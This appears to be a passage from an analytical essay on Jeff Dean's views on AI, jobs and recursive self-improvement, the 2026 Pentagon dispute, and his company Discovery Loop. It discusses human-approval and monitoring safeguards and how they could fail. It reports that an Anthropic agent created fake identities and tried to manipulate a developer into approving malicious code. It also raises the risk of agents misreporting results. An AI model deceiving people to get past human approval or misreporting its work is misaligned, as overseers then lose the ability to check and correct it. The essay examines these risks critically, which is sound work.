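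Employment figures available in 2026 give the paper some support. Lemire (2026) pointed out in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that America had more software developers per head in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly to about $148,000. CBINEWS, a Chinese trade news site, reported that unemployment in technology occupations was 2.8% in July 2026, against 4.3% nationally, although those occupations had lost about 26,000 workers that month.

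People starting their careers have done much worse. Hollingsworth and Forster (2026), in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*, put unemployment among recent computer science and computer engineering graduates at about 7.1%. Philosophy and art history graduates were more likely to have jobs. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported that software job listings rose 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while young developers' employment fell 20%.

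AI probably isn't the only cause. Software postings on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and huge numbers of students had enrolled during the boom. Still, the split between senior and junior developers complicates the paper's argument. The paper cites experiments in which AI helped less-experienced workers most, and presents this as promising. But a tool that lets a beginner do better work may also let a senior developer manage without the beginner. Elasticity can at best predict the total number of programmers, which could hold up for years while entry-level jobs become scarcer.

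Cuéllar and colleagues chose not to discuss artificial general intelligence, beyond noting that progress on it might accelerate both the benefits and the risks, so they left out the question of what happens when AI can do the whole job. This was a reasonable way to keep a paper on near-term effects to a manageable length. But they thought the best bet was to assume that AI progress would "continue or speed up", and if so, their advice might not hold for long. Their argument about jobs depends on people keeping part of the work, and their argument about safety depends on people being able to spot the machine's errors. They do not answer Hinton's or Bostrom's worries about control.

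### A feedback loop in AI research

Patel raised the subject that the paper had set aside when he interviewed Dean and Noam Shazeer, who were then leading Gemini together. He published the interview in February 2025, though they had probably recorded it the previous December. Dean said Gemini's researchers tried many ideas on small models, tested the promising ones at larger sizes, and then combined those that still worked in one very expensive training run. He thought better algorithms and data had contributed at least as much to each new generation as bigger hardware. If AI ran most of the search for improvements, with researchers "just gently steering", it might go 100 times faster. According to The Decoder, Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, plans to automate large-scale machine-learning experiments first.

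He also wanted chip design to go far faster. Designing one chip took about 150 people 12 to 18 months, and he hoped a few people could do it with an automated search. Better chips and algorithms would produce better AI, which could then improve the next chips and algorithms.

Some steps would stay slow, such as making an advanced chip, which takes a factory three to five months. Shazeer added that experiments at the largest scale don't speed up, and that improvements that work separately fail to work together about half the time. Patel asked whether AI might still pass through the upper range of human intelligence at an accelerating pace. Shazeer answered "Quite possibly" and Dean said "Yeah".

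Dean then turned to reliability. Models of the time, he said, could break a problem into five or ten steps, and perhaps 80% of the time they would get a ten-step problem entirely right. He wanted them to be right 90% of the time on problems of 100 to 1,000 steps. This sounds like a rise of ten percentage points on longer problems, but it is a much bigger change than that. If every step has the same chance of success *p* and the steps are independent, the chance of getting *n* steps right is *p*^*n*:

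- 80% on 10 steps means an error rate of 2.2% per step, or one mistake in about 45 steps.
- 90% on 100 steps means 0.105% per step, or one in about 950, which is a 21-fold improvement.
- 90% on 1,000 steps means 0.0105% per step, or one in about 9,500, which is a 210-fold improvement.

Without any improvement per step, the model would finish a 100-step problem correctly only 11% of the time, and a 1,000-step problem almost never. But real steps aren't independent. A model that corrects its own mistakes can succeed with less reliable steps, while one bad assumption at the start can make all the later steps wrong. If models learn to check their work, progress on long tasks could therefore come much faster than the 210-fold figure suggests.

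### Safety as an engineering problem

Dean was more careful with Patel than he had been on Reddit in 2016. He worried about misinformation and automated hacking, and said he stood "somewhere in the middle" between people who expected AI to overwhelm humanity and people who saw nothing to worry about. He cited "Shaping AI" in support. "Shaping AI" takes a middle position on how much to regulate AI, but it doesn't cover AGI, so it offers little support for a middle position on whether people could lose control of AGI.

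Dean said that preventing a computer from taking over was "an engineering problem". He compared it to aircraft software, where engineers have a good record of making something risky safe. Patel objected that nobody gives a 737 a lot of compute and gets back version 1,000 a couple of years later. Developers can usually fix a badly trained chatbot once they notice the fault. But if a system with the wrong goals helped to build its successors, the fault might go unnoticed until there were a million copies of something as capable as Dean. Patel called this "a million evil Jeff Deans", and Dean replied by asking where they would get the training data.

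Dean's later remarks in the conversation reveal another weakness in the comparison. Aircraft engineers write down what each piece of software must do and check the code against it. Dean said that one of the beauties of deep learning is that nobody has to understand every feature, and that "we don't necessarily care what every neuron in the Gemini model is doing" if the whole system behaves well. That may be fine for a product whose failures are visible and reversible, but Patel was asking about failures that might be hidden and irreversible.

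Dean proposed safeguards. An AI system could explore research ideas and report its results, but a person would decide whether a new algorithm went into the core code. Google would study what its models could do and decline to deploy harmful ones. It would also let people use a model only through an app or an API, a controlled connection that other programs use to send requests to the model, so that the company could see how people used the model and limit what the model did.

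Requiring human approval would stop an AI system from rewriting its successor unless someone agreed, but how much this protects depends on whether that person understands the change. Dean wanted to vet far more ideas with researchers steering only gently, and the more ideas they vetted, the less attention each would get. "Shaping AI" warns that people tend to overtrust AI systems. The interface is a sensible defence against malicious customers, but it doesn't protect against a model that causes trouble inside the company, where the feedback loop would run. Patel also asked what test a model should pass before Google let it write the code for its successors, and Dean didn't name one.

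Shazeer instead argued that analysing text is easier than generating it, so language models could check other models' output and flag anything dangerous. This is often true, as with sudoku, where checking a solution takes less skill than finding one. It is much less certain for code that a capable system has written to look harmless. Patel pointed out that AI would eventually write much of the checking software too, in which case the checker might share the faults it was supposed to find.

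### Models made of separate parts

Dean also wanted to change how Google built its models. Gemini already used a "mixture of experts", in which different parts of a network handle different inputs, but Google trained all the parts together. He imagined a hundred teams each improving one part. A few people interested in Southeast Asian languages, for example, could train a module and attach it to the larger model without retraining that model from scratch. Modules could vary greatly in size, and some could hold private data that only certain users could access. When Patel suggested that such a model might help to improve itself, Dean wondered whether it would be "just like an incrementally growing blob" rather than have separate versions.

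This would make some tests easier. Dean proposed freezing the rest of the model, swapping in a new module and comparing the results, so that engineers could trace a fault to one part and remove it. But modules that work well separately may not work well together, as Shazeer's remark about improvements failing to combine suggests. Twenty modules in two versions each would give more than a million possible models, too many to evaluate. Dean also suggested distilling the growing model into a smaller, fixed one for each use, perhaps once a day or once an hour. Testers could at least examine that fixed copy, but hourly updates would leave them very little time to evaluate its safety.

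## The Pentagon dispute, Dean's departure and Discovery Loop, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025, three months after the Patel interview, Dean spoke at AI Ascent, a conference run by the venture capital firm Sequoia. An audience member asked how soon an AI could work around the clock at the level of a junior engineer. "Not that far," Dean said. When the host pressed him for a date, he answered, "I will claim that's probably possible in the next year-ish." The introduction to the transcript, Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, calls this a bold prediction that such systems would exist within a year, which omits Dean's "probably possible". Because he had named a job and a rough date, this forecast was much easier to check than his 2017 guess about AGI.

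He told another questioner that a virtual engineer would have to not only write code but also run tests, track down performance problems and use the tools that human engineers use. He expected it to learn much of this by reading documentation and trying things out in virtual environments. He said agents (programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps) could then do some but not most of what people do on a computer.

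In July 2026 Dean told the start-up investor Y Combinator that his forecast had largely held, and that models had progressed on complex tasks faster than he expected. The interview appears in Chinese in 张's *Google首席科学家Jeff Dean：AI已达初级工程师水平*. He said agents could now work on some problems for days or even weeks. He and his longtime colleague Sanjay Ghemawat had written instructions for an agent to repeatedly measure the speed of some library code, change the code and measure again.

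Dean was judging his own work, but his assessment seems fair. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that in August OpenAI said an unreleased model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science. That would be far beyond a junior engineer's ability. People still chose the research goals and checked the results, but supervisors do the same for junior engineers.

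### Google's weapons ban and the Pentagon's demand

On 4 February 2025 Google revised its AI Principles and removed the 2018 bans on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. Google would now judge whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms, which the 2018 version had allowed for other harms but not for weapons. Without the bans, employees and customers could no longer tell in advance which weapons and surveillance work Google would refuse, and would find out when a contract arrived.

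A year later the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic reportedly refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and officials considered labelling it a "supply chain risk", a step that would also hamper its work with military contractors. Transformer's *The DoD fight is about much more than Anthropic* reported that xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms. A Pentagon official said OpenAI and Google had agreed in principle, but neither had signed. The word "lawful" offered limited reassurance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that AI might make it possible to list everyone who disagreed with the government, even those who had never said so openly.

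Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to comply. Hours later Dean posted twice on X, according to Telecomlive's *Google AI scientist Jeff Dean may have just agreed with what Anthropic*. He endorsed Harvard professor Boaz Barak's comment that "the last thing I want is government using AI for mass surveillance of Americans". He also shared the weapons pledge he had signed in 2018.

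Anthropic sued over the supply-chain designation, and on 9 March Dean signed an amicus brief (a submission from people outside a lawsuit) supporting Anthropic. The signers worked for competing laboratories and argued that Anthropic's technical and policy concerns were legitimate. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had asked Dean to sign. Google did not file a brief, though Microsoft did. The New York Times reported on 18 March that the Google employees' signatures had added to some officials' doubts about relying on the company. A judge later described the designation as illegal retaliation against Anthropic for its speech.

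### Google's deal and Turner's criticism

On 27 April news broke that Google had signed its own classified deal with the Pentagon. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reported that several employees had said publicly that they resigned over it. Turner, one of those who left, said the contract permits all lawful uses and that its ethical limits are only non-binding statements of what the military "should not" do. He considered these terms weaker than OpenAI's.

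Google had a case for the deal. Hassabis argued that the company needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail, and he told staff that Google's principles had not changed. Google had also stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. Managers reassured employees that the military would access Gemini only through an API.

Turner accepted that the drone decision showed the review had some influence. But reviewers can't weigh the harms of a use they never hear about, and he thought Google would learn very little through the API. He guessed that Gemini would run on servers inside a closed military network, where Google could not see the requests. If so, Google would be unable to use one of the safeguards Dean had described to Patel, which was to watch how people use a model and limit what it does.

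Turner criticised Dean for not stopping the deal, which he thought Dean could probably have done. Dean co-led Gemini, and Turner reasoned that the threat of losing him would worry Pichai more than the resignation of a hundred ordinary engineers. Turner organised a petition in which about 250 colleagues asked Dean to act. He also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body, whose members the chief scientist would appoint. Google could overrule the body but would have to disclose this to its AI staff in a yearly report. At lunch on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean lead the body, but Dean did not take up the idea.

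When the deal emerged without binding limits, Turner inferred that Dean had never threatened to leave. He also thought Dean was breaking the weapons pledge by continuing to build Gemini. In his view, a signer in Dean's position should explain how staying was consistent with the pledge, admit they no longer held to it, or quit.

The inference about Dean's private conduct is weak. Threats can fail, and the Pentagon had just shown how it treated a company that refused. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal, though he thinks Google should then have walked away. He is also a party to the dispute, because he ran the campaign that failed. He credits Dean as the only Google executive to act publicly, which did some harm to Google's standing with the Pentagon.

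The charge about the pledge is harder to answer. The pledge doesn't define "support", and Turner doesn't show that the military has used Gemini in an autonomous weapon. But Dean was helping to lead work on Gemini, which Google had agreed to supply to the military, apparently with no binding exclusion for such weapons. It would have been reasonable to expect him to explain how he reconciled this work with the pledge, and Turner knew of no such explanation.

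After Dean left in August, Turner added a note to his account saying that Dean had now honoured the pledge. Turner acknowledged that no public information connected the departure to the Pentagon deal.

### Leaving Google

Google announced on 5 August 2026 that Dean was leaving to start Discovery Loop with his colleagues Ghemawat, Google Brain co-founder Quoc Le and DeepMind vice president Oriol Vinyals. Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind the same day, though a spokesperson told Axios that the two moves were unconnected. Google lost them at a bad time. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, noted that the next flagship Gemini model was months late and that Shazeer had already gone to OpenAI. Pichai wrote in Google's memo *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Dean wanted "to try something new".

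At Stanford on 7 August, Dean said he left for the focus of a small company, where everyone can work on one goal. He added that a well-funded team can now rent the computing power that only companies like Google used to have. 刘 (2026), in *只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业*, reported these remarks in Chinese, and also reported that Pichai had met the founders several times to try to keep them. Dean had already told Hemmadi (2025), in *AI sovereignty and talent wars won’t slow Google down, chief scientist says*, in December 2025 that a small group might have ideas far better than the leading models of the day.

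Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. 虎嗅网's *Jeff Dean离开Google后首亮相* (2026) describes the purpose as advancing science and sharing the results. Dean told The New York Times that the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. The legal form allows directors to do that, for instance by delaying a risky product. It does not require any particular safety measure, and members of the public generally can't sue if the directors neglect the purpose.

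Google's parent, Alphabet, is an investor in Discovery Loop, and Google supplies its cloud computing. These ties make it less likely that Dean left in protest at the military deal, though they don't rule it out. Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that by December the company had 43 people and had raised $1.2 billion. Its more than 200 individual investors include Hinton and Hennessy, a co-author of "Shaping AI".

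### The research loop

In most experimental research, someone proposes an experiment, sets it up, runs it, studies the result, and uses it to choose the next experiment. Discovery Loop wants AI models to do all of this, with thousands of experiments running in parallel. It believes the approach can work on any problem in science or engineering with a measurable outcome.

Dean gave an example of the time this could save in a talk with Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. 新浪科技's *Jeff Dean对话李飞飞* (2026) reported the talk in Chinese in early November. If an experiment finishes at two in the morning, a researcher may not look at it until eight, while an automated system can start the next one immediately. The system could also combine the results of different teams, which spend much of their time in a large project waiting for one another.

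The company is starting with machine learning and hardware design because experiments in those fields can run entirely on computers. In biology or materials science, somebody has to prepare samples, operate equipment and wait for materials to react. Another advantage of machine learning is that Discovery Loop can use the results itself. It plans to use its automated research to improve its own models and software before moving on to chips, drugs and materials.

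Dean had worked on part of this before. About ten years earlier, Google's researchers had used architecture search, the technique behind the disputed carbon estimate, to find better neural networks. At that time, engineers had to write a complicated program specifying which designs the search could try. Dean told Li that a researcher can now describe the goal in ordinary language and let an agent design the models and run the tests.

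When Li complained that Silicon Valley used the term "recursive self-improvement" too loosely, Dean distinguished it from using AI to improve a separate system. An AI system might test many designs for a network that reads MRI scans and keep the most accurate. This improves the network, but it doesn't make the AI system better at research. The process becomes recursive only if the AI system also improves itself, so that it proposes better experiments in the next round. By this definition, Discovery Loop's plan to work on its own models first is an attempt at recursive self-improvement.

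Dean told Li it was unrealistic to expect such a loop to accelerate without limit, because training runs and experiments always take time. He is surely right, but the worry Patel had put to him would still be justified if AI systems changed faster than people could check the changes. That might happen even in a loop with firm physical limits.

### What the founders have said about human control

The founders have said very little publicly about safety. On its website, the company says it wants AI to be a "deeply positive, empowering force for humanity", and lists securing cyberspace among the problems it hopes to take on. Neither the website nor Dean's December post mentions safety tests, limits on what agents may change, or a point at which a person must approve a change. At Stanford in August, Dean said that the "vast majority" of uses of AI were "incredibly positive for the world" (Fore,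 2026, *Ex-Google chief scientist tells Gen Z the trick is not to master*). When Li raised students' anxiety about jobs, Dean replied that people would still have to decide what they wanted to accomplish together.

He had been more specific in 2025, when he told Patel that an AI system could explore ideas but a person would decide whether a new algorithm went into the core code. Discovery Loop may well work this way. Liu reported that people and AI would propose ideas together at first, although the company wants to automate more of the process over time. Dean wrote in a December post that the company's software gives it "complete control" over how agents write code and where experiments run, and also lets it "automatically improve" its systems based on the results. The company has built a version control system, which could help people trace and undo a harmful change. But Dean didn't say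 in the post whether anyone has to approve a change before it takes effect.

The company's productivity target makes that question more pressing. Dean hopes eventually to make experts 20 to 50 times as productive. If productivity means experiments per expert, an expert who used to spend ten hours on each experiment would have 30 minutes at 20 times the rate and 12 minutes at 50 times. That time would have to cover all the expert's remaining work, including checking for hidden faults. The company could have people review only the few changes that go into its core system, but then it would need a reliable way to identify those changes.

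In August, the UK's AI Security Institute revealed that an Anthropic agent had created fake identities and tried to manipulate a real developer into approving malicious code. Axios reported that this happened during an unusually permissive cybersecurity test and caused no known harm. The incident was very different from an agent secretly altering its successor, but the agent was trying to get past human approval, the safeguard Dean had relied on most in 2025.

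### Evidence on automated AI research

刘 reported that Le has conceded that today's models are not very good at coming up with new ideas worth trying. This seriously limits a company that wants to automate the whole cycle, because running experiments faster helps little if the ideas behind them are poor.

Inaccurate reporting would be another problem for an automated loop. If a system uses its own exaggerated report to choose the next experiment, the error carries forward. Discovery Loop's insistence on measurable outcomes should help, as long as the measurements don't come from the agent's own summary.

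Axios reported in August that Anthropic says its model Claude already helps build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. Axios added that AI could not yet repeatedly help build stronger successors with minimal human guidance.

An outside estimate gives some support to Anthropic's view and Dean's plan. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated on 5 November that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It thought the use of AI in research was probably an important reason, 新浪科技 reported. The estimate covers tasks with clearly measurable results, the kind on which Discovery Loop expects to do best. METR added that AI could not yet do significant research on its own in the key stages of training a model.

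Discovery Loop has published no comparable measurement. In the talk with Li, Dean said that about 20 automated improvement loops were running. In his December post, he wrote that the company had run more than 5,000 in total and that "based on various metrics" its staff were at least ten times as productive as people the founders had seen elsewhere. He didn't name the metrics or say how much the loops had improved anything. Even a well-measured tenfold advantage would not show how much automation contributed, because talent and generous computing power could account for much of it.
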